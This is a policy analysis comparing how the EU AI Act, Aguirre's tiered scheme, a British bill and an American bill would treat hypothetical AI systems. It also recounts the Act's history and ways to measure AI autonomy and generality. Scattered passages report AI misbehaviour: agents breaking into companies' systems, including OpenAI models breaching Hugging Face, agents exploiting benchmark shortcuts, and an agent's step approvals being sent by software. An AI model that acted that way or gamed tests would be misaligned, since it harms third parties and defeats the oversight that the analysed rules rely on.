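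### The protein model

The protein model was trained with twice the compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, but that presumption covers only general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that works only with proteins is not general-purpose, so the presumption does not apply to it.

This result is disputed because of the argument that ESM3, the much smaller protein model discussed earlier, is general-purpose. If that argument succeeded, the hypothetical model would immediately be presumed to carry systemic risk, and its maker would have to notify the Commission.

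The American bill uses the same figure but would have the opposite result, because its pause, as Stan describes it, applies whether or not a model is general-purpose. The maker would have to stop developing the protein model, even though Casar wants to leave room for medical breakthroughs. If the model could help someone design a biological weapon, the bill might also ban it permanently.

A protein model's ability to help design a weapon is a direct reason for concern, and a much better one than the amount of compute used to train it. That amount does not show that the model could escape human control or compete with people at most tasks, and a smaller model might have the same ability to help design a weapon.

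Aguirre's scheme is more lenient. The model is strong only in intelligence, like AlphaFold, so it normally goes in RT-1. Its maker would have to report the training run because it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but could claim the exemption from strict liability for narrow systems. Regulators might put the model in a higher tier if it had expert knowledge of viruses.

Under the British bill, the result depends on how much the scientist contributes. A scientist who sets the target, rejects most of the designs and decides what to test is directing the work. Someone who enters a known toxin and asks for a more stable version contributes very little. If the model can do the rest, it may be able to design a weapon "independently", and the draft does not require it to produce the weapon too. The model's developer would then risk prosecution for materially improving that ability.

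### The coding agent

The Act allows the coding agent on the market because its ordinary use is lawful and its provider can manage the model's risks. The model's training compute was fifty times the threshold, so the systemic-risk duties clearly apply. According to the European Commission, the Act's transparency rules also apply if the agent deals with people or generates content. None of these rules requires the provider to make the agent less capable or less independent.

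The agent would fall in RT-3 under Aguirre's scheme. Its compute is half the limit he proposes, but its maker would still need a safety guarantee that nobody can currently give for an agent like this.

Under the British bill, the agent could stay on sale, but its maker could not deliberately make it better at breaking into networks. The bill would also restrict how customers use it. A bank could let the agent rewrite payment software overnight, but an AI laboratory would commit an offence if it let the same agent choose and run its own experiments on new models.

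The American bill would stop further development of the agent during the pause. The precursor rule determines whether it would also end sales. According to Reason, this rule would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in a September press release that current models could already automate such research and get round restrictions to hack into computers. On that reading, the coding agent would be illegal even if customers used it only to maintain accounting software.

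Reason's interpretation seems more likely to be right than Stan's milder account, because it fits what Casar told reporters about banning systems with precursor traits. But under that interpretation, the temporary pause would hardly matter for the best agents, since the permanent ban would already cover them.

### The in-house agent

Three of the rules would ban the in-house agent. Its training used twice the compute that Aguirre's cap allows, so the cap would prohibit it before its maker could argue that it was safe. The British bill would ban the work it does, because it chooses the methods of AI research without a person approving each important stage. The American bill would ban its capacity to do that work, and according to Reason, the ban covers internal deployment. The pause would also apply.

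The result under the AI Act depends on whether its model duties cover models that companies never sell, which is disputed. They don't apply on the narrower reading. Under the broader one, use of this model by staff in Dublin triggers the systemic-risk duties, but the research could continue if the maker judged the risks acceptable.

This is the most serious difference between the Act and the other rules, because work like this is already speeding up AI development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason.

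Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a law could ban the in-house agent without stopping work on the protein model. Its effect on the coding agent would depend on whether Congress banned self-improving research or every system capable of it. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

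### The small agent

The small agent is a test of whether a compute threshold can miss a capable system. Its training compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth below the EU threshold. That total includes the compute that the coding agent used to generate the training text, which counts under the Commission's guidelines. The small agent's provider has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data, but not the systemic-risk duties.

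The European Commission could still designate the small agent's model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, but the provider would not have to notify the Commission. If the same company made both agents, officials might hear about the smaller one while supervising the larger. They might much more easily miss a separate company that had trained its model on the coding agent's outputs.

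The American pause would also miss the small agent. The precursor rule would cover it because the agent can break into computers, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. *Reason* says the criminal penalties also cover recklessness, so the maker might not escape them by choosing not to test for hacking skills.

The coding agent and the small agent might both have met the broader definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's early September summary. Under the later bill, as Cappelletti describes it, matching people is no longer enough to meet the definition.

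Aguirre's method adds the coding agent's training compute to the small agent's, for a total of about 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the highest limit he would allow for the small-system exemption. Even without this calculation, the small agent would be in RT-3, because the tier depends on what the agent can do.

The British bill is unclear about what counts as an improvement. Its draft refers to a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity" in a precursor skill. If a court compared a small, newly trained agent with its own earlier state, learning to break into networks would count as an increase, so its maker might be guilty even though a better agent is already on sale. If the court compared the agent with existing systems, it would not be an improvement. The second reading restricts developers less, but it would let any number of companies copy a dangerous skill as long as none of them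 made it better.

### Changing one fact at a time

In the next table, each system keeps all its original facts except one.

| Change | AI Act | Aguirre's scheme | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion app (A) runs on the coding agent's model | Still banned | Now banned without a safety guarantee | Improving its precursor skills becomes a crime | Much more likely to be banned |
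| The city program (B) only withholds parking permits over unpaid parking fines | Probably no longer banned | No change | No change | No change |
| The protein model (C) gets tools and goals | No change (disputed) | Stricter duties | Probably gains a precursor skill | No change |
| The coding agent (D) ranks job applicants | High-risk duties from December 2027 | No change | No change | No change |
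| Engineers approve each stage of the in-house agent's (E's) research in advance | No change | No change | The ban on automated research no longer applies | No change |
| The small agent (F) gets another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training | Systemic-risk duties | No change | Depends on whether its skills improve | The pause now applies |

Suppose the protein model's maker connects it to software that orders DNA, runs laboratory tests and revises the designs until a protein meets a target. Under Aguirre's scheme, the new system is strong in autonomy as well as intelligence. It moves to RT-2, so its maker must register it before training and have it audited before release. The British bill is also more likely to apply, because no scientist now chooses between the designs. The Commission's view would probably not change, since the model still works only with proteins. But if the maker used a general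 language model to plan the experiments, systemic-risk duties could apply to that model.

If the coding agent's maker sells it for ranking job applicants, the Act classifies it as high-risk. Its status under the three capability restrictions doesn't change, because it has gained no new ability. If an employer then used it to judge employees' emotions from their webcams, the Act would ban that use.

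The engineers' approval matters only in Britain, and only for the ban on automated research. Reading a summary the next morning would not count as approval. Even with their approval, the agent's maker could be prosecuted for improving its hacking skills. The American bill would apply even if the engineers approved everything, because the agent would still be able to automate research. Their approval would not affect Aguirre's compute cap either, but a version of the agent trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below the cap and move to RT-3, where the maker could at least apply for approval.

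The small agent's extra training brings its total training compute to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both the EU presumption and the American pause then apply, even if the agent has become only slightly better at writing invoices.

Aguirre's scheme can also treat equally capable agents differently because of compute. If the small agent had learned the same skills from text written by people, its total under his method would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it also ran slowly enough, its maker could claim the small-system exemption from strict liability. The agent would still be in RT-3 and need a safety guarantee before release, but someone it harmed would usually have to prove the maker was at fault.

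## Why the EU chose uses and training compute

In 2020 and 2021, the EU based most of the Act on how AI is used, at a time when the harms lawmakers could point to came mainly from fairly simple systems. It added the training-compute threshold in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, to settle a dispute over general-purpose models. Autonomy came up from the start, and Parliament twice proposed rules that depended partly on it. The Commission's 2021 proposal doesn't explain why autonomy did not become a trigger for the Act's rules, so that part of the explanation is inference.

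### The options the Commission compared

In its first plan, a White Paper published in February 2020, the Commission suggested treating AI as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. Healthcare is a sensitive sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment software would not normally justify special rules.

The public consultation drew 1,215 responses. Most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published in April 2021. About 43 per cent wanted compulsory requirements only for high-risk applications, while 31 per cent doubted that the requirements should be limited in this way.

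The Commission then dropped the sector test because a sensitive sector can contain harmless software, such as a program that manages a court's documents. It decided to list specific uses instead and compared five versions of a possible law in an impact assessment.

| Option | What it involved | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Companies could earn an EU label for trustworthy AI | Risky systems might never apply for it |
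| 2. Sector laws | Separate rules for problems such as biased recruitment software | Effective where rules existed, but with gaps and inconsistencies |
| 3. Risk-based law | A few bans, and binding requirements for high-risk uses | Effective at a moderate cost |
| 3+. Risk-based law with codes | Option 3, plus voluntary codes for other AI | Preferred |
| 4. Law for all AI | The same requirements for every system | Best protection, but at a disproportionate cost |

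The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave the first version of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion. It approved a substantially revised version in March 2021, a month before the Commission published its proposal.

None of the five options would have regulated AI according to how capable, general or autonomous it was. Even option 4, the broadest, would have applied the same requirements to a spam filter and the most advanced system in the world. The Commission therefore did not compare a use-based law with a restriction on capability.

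The Commission considered letting each company judge its own system's risk against general criteria. This could have caught dangerous uses that the official list missed, but the Commission rejected it because companies would not have known whether the law applied to them. The later systemic-risk rules leave some of that uncertainty in place. A company can use the compute threshold to determine whether it has duties, but it has to work out for itself which risks its model poses.

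### Why a product-safety law needs a purpose

The Commission said it based the high-risk tier on intended purpose because EU product safety law already worked this way. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices must show that a product is safe for what it is meant to do before they sell it. The Commission wanted AI in such products to go through the same checks, and used the same approach for stand-alone software.

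Most of the high-risk requirements would make little sense without a stated purpose. A program that identifies images correctly 95 per cent of the time may be excellent for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for finding tumours. The provider also needs to know the purpose to choose test data, write the instructions and decide what a human supervisor should look out for. If another company gives the system a new, high-risk purpose, that company can take on the provider's duties.

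Five years and several generations of AI later, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) still start from what a system is "intended to be used" for.

### The Commission's other reasons for regulating uses

The law's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also suited a product law. It lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works properly. Some countries were already considering their own AI laws, and a company selling recruitment software might have had to follow different rules in each. The Commission used Article 16, on data protection, for the limits on police use of biometric identification.

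This legal basis probably explains some of the Act's focus on sale, but it doesn't explain all of it. The Commission described its aim as harmonising rules on the development of AI as well as its sale and use.

The EU also aimed for technological neutrality, because a law written around one technique could favour competing techniques and soon become outdated. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the resulting framework as focused on specific uses of AI, with a technology-neutral definition. The Commission's draft was not entirely consistent with this aim, since it included an annex of AI techniques, which the final Act dropped.

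Technological neutrality is a weak argument against capability restrictions. A rule based on autonomy or generality could cover any technique, because both describe what a system does rather than how engineers built it. The compute threshold is arguably less neutral, because it assumes that developers will keep making models more capable by using more training compute.

The concern for fundamental rights is a better explanation. The Commission wanted to protect people's dignity, privacy and equality, and the cases it knew about involved powerful institutions using systems with limited capabilities. A Dutch court had ruled against SyRI, a program the government used to look for possible welfare fraud, because it was not transparent and intruded too far into private life. Amsterdam had used a tool that drew on postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin, to assess the risk that children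 would reoffend. Either program could damage someone's life without acting on its own or being good at any other task.

The Commission also limited its high-risk list to systems "whose risks have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". That was a sensible test in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and it gave lawmakers little reason to write rules for general-purpose agents. Agents have since broken into real companies' systems, so in 2026 the same test does give lawmakers a reason to write such rules.

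The proposal says that "AI should be a tool for people" as an aim of the whole law, but the Commission did not turn this aim into a limit on how independent a system could be.

### Autonomy in Parliament's earlier proposals

The European Parliament had begun with autonomy in its 2017 resolution asking the Commission for legislation on robots. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. Members reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the harder it is to treat them as "simple tools" of a manufacturer, owner or user.

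They therefore proposed an EU register of advanced robots. They also thought a trainer's responsibility for harm caused by a robot should grow with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. And they asked the Commission to study whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

Parts of the resolution describe the agents of 2026 quite well. Members worried about machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. But their criteria for a smart robot required at least a minor physical support, so the register would probably not have covered an agent that exists only as software.

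One answer was to rely on existing product law. EU law on machinery, general product safety and civil aviation already applied to robots, according to a reply to Parliament's request covered in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament no longer saw any need to give AI legal personality. It wanted the operators of high-risk autonomous systems to pay for the harm those systems caused, even if the operators had done nothing wrong. A system would be high-risk if its autonomous operation had a significant potential to harm people "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

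In the draft law attached to the resolution, members contrasted people in a public square, who do not know that an autonomous system might harm them, with a hospital patient who has agreed to surgery involving AI. The people in the square have no contract with the operator, and they would struggle to prove that anyone was at fault.

This reasoning fits the break-ins of summer 2026 better than anything in the Act's high-risk list does. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and nobody had directed the models to attack it. Even so, Parliament's rule might not have applied, because it would have covered only the systems listed in an annex, which the Commission was to review at least every six months.

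### Why autonomy did not become a trigger

This is probably largely because Parliament was trying to solve a different problem. Autonomy matters in liability law because it can break the link between a person's decision and the resulting harm, so a victim may be unable to show who was careless. A safety law applies before anyone is hurt, and it can require the company to test its product whether or not a person will direct each step.

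Parliament's draft took account of a system's purpose, how people used it, and how severe and likely the harm was, as well as its autonomy. On the same day, members adopted a separate resolution on the ethics of AI that identified high-risk systems by their sectors and uses, including recruitment, lending and the grading of students. The Commission had that list when it drew up its own, and the two largely overlap.

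Legal certainty may also have been a reason to regulate uses. A company knows whether it is selling software to rank job applicants, but in 2021 it would have found it much harder to say whether that software was autonomous enough to fall under a special rule.

The Commission still counted autonomy among the characteristics that it thought made AI risky, along with opacity, complexity, unpredictability and dependence on data. Governments had also asked it to deal with "partially autonomous behaviour". The response was to require human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 7 of the final Act also requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts, and whether a person can override it, before adding a use to the high-risk list. Autonomy can therefore help justify a new entry on the list, but the entry has to describe a use.

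Parliament wanted general strict liability for AI, but the directive the Commission proposed in 2022 left it out and would instead have made fault easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims can still use the EU's revised product liability law, which now covers software, but they have to show that the product was defective.

### General-purpose AI before and after ChatGPT

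A law based on intended purpose is hard to apply to a model that has no particular purpose. In 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, addressed this problem in a compromise text. The text added an article that left general-purpose AI systems outside the law until someone gave them a purpose that the law covered.

The institutions changed their minds several times over the next two years.

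| Date | Text | What triggered duties for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Nothing specific; only a system's intended purpose |
| November 2021 | Council's compromise text | A covered purpose, chosen by whoever adapted the system |
| December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | The possibility of a high-risk use |
| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | Generality |
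| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Nothing binding on models beyond self-regulation |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Generality for basic duties, high-impact capabilities for stricter ones, with compute as the presumption |

The Council adopted its 2022 position six days after the release of ChatGPT, so governments had negotiated it without knowing what effect ChatGPT would have. They still focused on how AI would be used, but for general-purpose systems they had to guess at the uses. They wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways, and the Commission would have worked out the details later. A provider could have avoided these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith.

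By the following spring, some of Parliament's negotiators wanted further action. Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) reports that 12 members working on the Act signed a letter urging the American president and the head of the Commission to convene a world summit. They were responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model at the time. The members rejected the open letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that very powerful AI needed significant political action.

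Parliament's position in June went further than the Council's but stopped well short of a pause. It introduced duties for "foundation models", which it defined as models that were trained on broad data, produced general output and could be adapted to many different tasks. Their providers would have had to identify and reduce risks, test the models and register them in an EU database. Because the duties were triggered by generality, they would have applied to a small university's language model as well as to GPT-4.

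France, Germany and Italy objected in November. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, because the risks lay in how people used it. The Commission had relied on the same argument in 2021. The three governments proposed that companies developing foundation models should follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had promising AI companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and critics suspected that this mattered more than legal principle, though both could have influenced them.

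The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Providers of all general-purpose models would have basic duties, with exemptions for many open-source models, and only providers of models with systemic risk would have the heavier ones. Parliament got binding rules for models, while the three governments got a light regime for most companies and codes of practice as a way to comply. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the Council approved it in May.

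### Where the figure of 10^25 came from

A rule with two levels needed a criterion to separate them. Generality would not work, because a modest chatbot and the best model in the world were both general. Autonomy would not have been much use in 2023 either, because a threshold based on it might well have missed GPT-4. People were experimenting with agents, but these were unreliable, and the models that worried lawmakers mostly answered questions in a chat window.

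The negotiators do not appear to have published a calculation to justify the 10^25 FLOP threshold. When the Commission explained the deal, it said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. No one had measured a jump in danger at 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold looks like a round number just below the leading models of late 2023.

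The figure also excluded nearly every European model at the time. That may have made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept, but this is a guess based on the timing, and the governments didn't give it as a reason.

President Biden had set a higher threshold a few weeks earlier, in his executive order of 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models, while the EU's threshold covered models already on sale. The EU also requires providers of models above its threshold to reduce risks as well as report them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the EU's threshold has stayed in place.

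The American order, unlike the EU's Act, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model, would have been well over that threshold, although it is far below the EU's. The lower threshold was evidently meant to cover smaller, narrower models that might be dangerous. The EU has a single threshold and leaves such models to individual designation.

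Hacker and colleagues trace the term "systemic risk" to financial regulation, where it became prominent after the 2008 crisis and refers to failures that spread from one institution to the next. Financial regulators look mainly at the connections between institutions, but the Act applies the term to the capabilities of individual models. Some scholars they cite see the label as more a precaution under uncertainty than a response to an identified threat to a system's stability. This view fits the Commission's own explanation of the 10^25 threshold quite well.

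### The case for compute, tested against agents

The Act's recitals call training compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and say the threshold is expected to change over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a fuller case for using compute. It argues that compute is easy to measure, available before a model is finished, possible for outsiders to verify, and closely related to how much a developer can afford to spend. These advantages explain why compute might appeal to a regulator, but they don't show what persuaded the negotiators.

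**Training compute can be known before release.** A company has to plan a large training run months ahead, so it can tell the AI Office about the model before anyone has used it. Tests of autonomy or generality need at least a partly trained model. Early notice is still useful, because a regulator that heard about a powerful agent only when it went on sale would have missed the period when the summer's break-ins happened. But a regulator can tell little from the early compute figure about what sort of agent the company is making. The same compute could produce a model that helps people write reports or one that is unusually good at breaking into networks.

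**Training compute is hard to dispute.** Two engineers with the same records should calculate similar totals, but they might disagree for weeks about whether an agent that asks for approval twice a day is autonomous, or whether a test gave it the right tools. A company also has some control over how well its model does in a test, but it can't easily hide thousands of chips in its accounts.

This advantage is smaller than it was in 2023. Companies now do more of their training in separate stages and use large models to produce smaller ones, so the total can change greatly depending on what the Commission decides to count. On the same facts, the small agent that learned from a larger agent's outputs is below the EU threshold but five times over Aguirre's highest limit for small systems.

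**The compute threshold spares small firms.** Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed. If a company could rent each chip for $2 an hour, that would cost about $11 million, before salaries, data or failed experiments. A university department or a five-person start-up is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, and a company with that much to spend on training can probably also pay for a safety team.

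The training-compute threshold is still a good way to spare small firms paperwork, but it is less good at protecting the public from dangerous models that those firms build. In 2023 a company needed a very large budget to make a model that could do anything very dangerous. By 2026 a developer can get much of that ability by using the outputs of somebody else's model or downloading one for free, and stay far below the threshold. A rule based on autonomy could cover a start-up's dangerous agent, but it could also cover thousands of harmless ones, such as agents that book meeting rooms.

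Early warning has held up best of these reasons, but it doesn't justify treating all models below the compute threshold as safe. The Act doesn't formally treat them that way, though a small office could easily end up doing so in practice.

### The case for uses, tested against agents

Over time, intended purpose has worked less consistently than training compute as a basis for regulation. It works well when an agent has one task. If a company sells an agent for ranking job applicants, regulators can ask how accurate it is, whether it treats women and men alike, and who checks its decisions.

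A general office agent may rank applicants, negotiate with a supplier and write software, and its provider can hardly test it for every task. The provider could rule out high-risk uses in its terms, but a customer may give the agent a broad goal and not notice when it starts ranking people. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. They also find that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly, although robustness fits best.

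Their example of the office shop shows how an AI's behaviour can depart from its intended purpose. Anthropic wanted Claude to stock products and make a profit. When staff told Claude that it was a computer program and could not deliver goods in person, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. A careful test of its pricing and stock control would not have covered that. The incident was harmless, but the summer's break-ins also fell outside the purpose of the tests in which they happened.

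There is still a strong case for regulating uses. People and organisations choose how they use a model, so the law can hold them responsible for that choice. The same face-recognition model can unlock a phone for its owner or help track a protester across a city. A rule about uses can prohibit the tracking and still allow the phone unlocking, whereas banning the model would prevent both.

Rules on uses also last longer. The ban on social scoring will make as much sense in ten years as it does today, however capable AI becomes. The compute threshold went from covering about two models to covering dozens within about two years. Definitions of autonomy and generality could also become outdated, since an agent that seemed remarkably independent in 2023 would look clumsy now.

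Capability restrictions also overlook some people, such as families who lose their housing benefit because of the city program. Defenders of rules about uses can fairly say that harms like this are already happening, while the worst harms that supporters of capability restrictions fear have not happened yet. Defenders can add that an AI agent does most of its damage in a particular setting, such as a bank or a hospital, where rules about uses can require a person to approve its most important actions.

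That last point is convincing as long as somebody has chosen the setting, but it fails when an agent leaves the setting its developer chose, as the OpenAI models did in the Hugging Face breach. No list of uses would have included that. A defender could reasonably reply that criminal law and the systemic-risk duties exist for such cases. But those duties apply to models whatever people use them for, and the EU added them in 2023 because a law about uses could not deal well with general-purpose AI.

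## Writing autonomy or generality into EU law

The EU chose compute partly because a company can count it. A law that restricted AI for being too autonomous or too general would need an equally usable measure, which a regulator could apply to a real product and whose result it could defend in court. Researchers have produced several measures of autonomy and generality, but none was designed to decide whether a product is legal.

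### Grading autonomy

One approach is to measure autonomy by how much the person using an agent still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five such levels. Its example is an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy, with the same model and tools at every level. The examples for levels 1 to 3 follow the paper's, and the other two are invented.

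| Level | The person's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reads reports while the person analyses the data, and the person can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks before it pays for a dataset |
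| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the person can only watch |

A regulator could often tell a product's level of autonomy from its design, without difficult tests. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can support regulation. But those levels cover only driving, while an office agent may do hundreds of tasks.

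An agent's autonomy level is also a poor measure of its danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator, so it is highly autonomous and almost harmless. A product can be classified one level lower without becoming any safer if its users approve every request without reading it.

Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours is the time a skilled person would need, about two working days, and not the time the model takes. The lengths are several times shorter if METR requires success 80 per cent of the time, so a legislator would have to choose a success rate as well as a number of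 hours.

A limit in hours would also become outdated quickly. Suppose a law set the limit at 40 hours when the best model could handle ten-hour tasks. If task length doubled every five months, as in the British tests of cyber skills, models would reach the limit in ten months.

Task length measures what an agent can do without help, while the five levels measure how much its designer lets it do. An agent that can finish a week's work may still have to ask permission before every step.

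The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a broader typology in February 2026. It sorts agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The last two criteria would let officials distinguish the calculator agent from one that runs a power grid. Legislators would still have to decide how much autonomy to allow.

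The word "agent" is hard to define in a statute. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents by whether they accomplish tasks independently, and Anthropic by whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. A refund program that uses a language model but follows steps an engineer fixed might be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

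### Grading generality

The Act already uses generality to define general-purpose models, but its threshold is low enough for a modest chatbot to meet. A tool-only rule would need a much higher threshold.

The obvious way to measure generality is to test a system on many kinds of task and count how many it does well. *Levels of AGI*, a scale from Google DeepMind, offers one way to define "well", by comparing the system with skilled adults. A system is competent if it does at least as well as half of them, and expert if it does at least as well as 90% of them.

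Researchers have also built sets of tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of those that Lassiter and Bent describe, tests agents on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten broad abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence. GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models, scored 27 and 57 per cent respectively, and neither got any points for storing new long-term memories.

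An average score across fields would be a poor trigger. A system that scores 95 per cent in five fields and 5 per cent in five others has the same average as one that scores 50 per cent in all ten, though the first could replace experts in half the fields and the second in none. Counting the fields in which a system reaches expert level would be better. Companies could still keep a product just below the limit, for instance by training it to be bad at tax law and music, and a customer might then be able to restore the missing skills cheaply.

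Test results also depend on the software around the model and on how much the tester spends. The Leaderboard found that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores. Under a legal limit, a company would instead want its product to score badly.

### One model in two products

Suppose a laboratory offers a model in a chat window, where it answers one question at a time. A start-up pays for access to the same model and writes a short program that sends it a goal, then carries out each command the model writes and reports the result back until the job is done. The chat product is at level 1 and the start-up's product may be at level 5, even though both use the same model.

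If a law tested only systems, the start-up would break it, but the laboratory could keep selling the model to anyone who wanted to write the same program. The laboratory would break a law that tested the model with tools attached, but the harmless chat window might then disappear too.

Aguirre would deal with this by counting a system as autonomous if somebody can easily make it so. Under the British bill, the test is whether a system can use a dangerous skill independently. A law could instead test the model for ability and the product for independence. For example, a hypothetical clause could cover any model that, with standard tools, can complete tasks that take a skilled person a week and reaches expert level in at least 20 of 30 listed occupations. Nobody could offer such a model in a product above level 3.

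Such a rule would have some sensible results. An agent that only books meeting rooms would be outside it because the agent is narrow. The small agent from the earlier comparison, which falls below the compute threshold, would probably be covered because the test concerns what it can do. The coding agent could stay on sale if a person guided its work.

The clause would be hard to enforce against customers who write their own software. When a customer's program requests the model's next step from the laboratory's server, the laboratory can't easily tell whether a person has read the previous step, because another program can send the approval. To know for certain, the laboratory would have to stop selling that kind of access or closely monitor its customers. It could do neither for models that anyone can download.

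### How autonomy affects duties for high-risk systems

The Act already takes autonomy into account once a system is high-risk for some other reason. Article 14 requires human oversight of such a system to match its risks, context of use and level of autonomy.

Under the draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, providers would also have to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify the characteristics that affect its risks, according to Nannini and colleagues. For example, a program might rank job applicants for a recruiter to review. If the provider lets it send rejection letters by itself, a mistake can reach hundreds of people before anyone notices. The provider would have to identify and reduce that new risk, perhaps by holding the letters for a day or requiring approval.

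More autonomy can therefore lead to more work for the provider indirectly, through the risks it creates. Nothing in their account suggests a fixed scale on which each level of autonomy brings a set list of duties. The standard was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish it by the end of the year, so its final wording could be different.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that its provider cannot trace. Once the high-risk rules apply, a hospital could not lawfully buy such an agent to prioritise emergency patients. This effectively bans some adaptive agents, but only for high-risk uses, so the hospital could still use the same agent to plan its menus.

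### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission can update parts of the Act through delegated acts. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and can extend that by another three, but they do not have to negotiate a new law.

| Route | What it can change | Could it ban autonomous, general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 51 | The compute threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | No |
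| Delegated act on Annex XIII | The criteria for designating a model below the threshold | No |
| Annual review of the bans | Nothing directly, but the Commission can recommend a change to Article 5 | Only if a new law follows |
| Full amendment | Any part of the Act, within the limits of the EU treaties | Yes |

A delegated act under Article 51 could probably add autonomy as an indicator of high-impact capabilities. For example, the Commission could presume systemic risk when a model with standard tools completes 40-hour tasks half the time. The small agent's provider would then have to notify the Commission, which it does not have to do today. Updating Annex XIII would be a smaller step, because autonomy is already one of its criteria. The Commission could specify how to measure autonomy, which would give providers a better idea of when to expect designation.

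Either change would affect only which models face the existing systemic-risk duties. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, so the Commission could not use a delegated act to create a ban or a new class of duties. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the list already covers. It could not add autonomy itself, because autonomy is not a use.

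### Amending the Act

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, and to report to Parliament and the Council. If the Commission found a ban on some autonomous systems necessary, it would have to propose a law. Parliament can ask for a proposal but cannot normally start the process itself.

The EU can amend the Act quickly. The Omnibus package, which included the bans on sexual imagery, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. In principle, Parliament and the Council could add an autonomy rule to a later amendment, as they did with those bans, even if the Commission had not proposed one.

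The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because almost nobody defended nudification apps after the Grok scandal, and the approaching deadline for the high-risk rules forced everyone to finish. By contrast, AI agents that work autonomously are a large and growing business, and any definition of them would affect companies that have done nothing wrong.

### A third tier for the largest models

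Legislators could also add a stricter tier above the systemic-risk rules. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed this in *Advanced AI*, a report published soon after Parliament approved the Act in 2024. The tier would cover models with "severe systemic risk", which the Act would presume above a second, higher compute threshold. Providers would have to limit the dangerous capabilities that these models develop during training and prevent hazardous models from leaking before release.

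The proposal comes closer to Aguirre's concerns than the current rules do, because it explicitly covers what a model learns while still in the laboratory. It would not cap autonomy or forbid companies from building highly capable agents.

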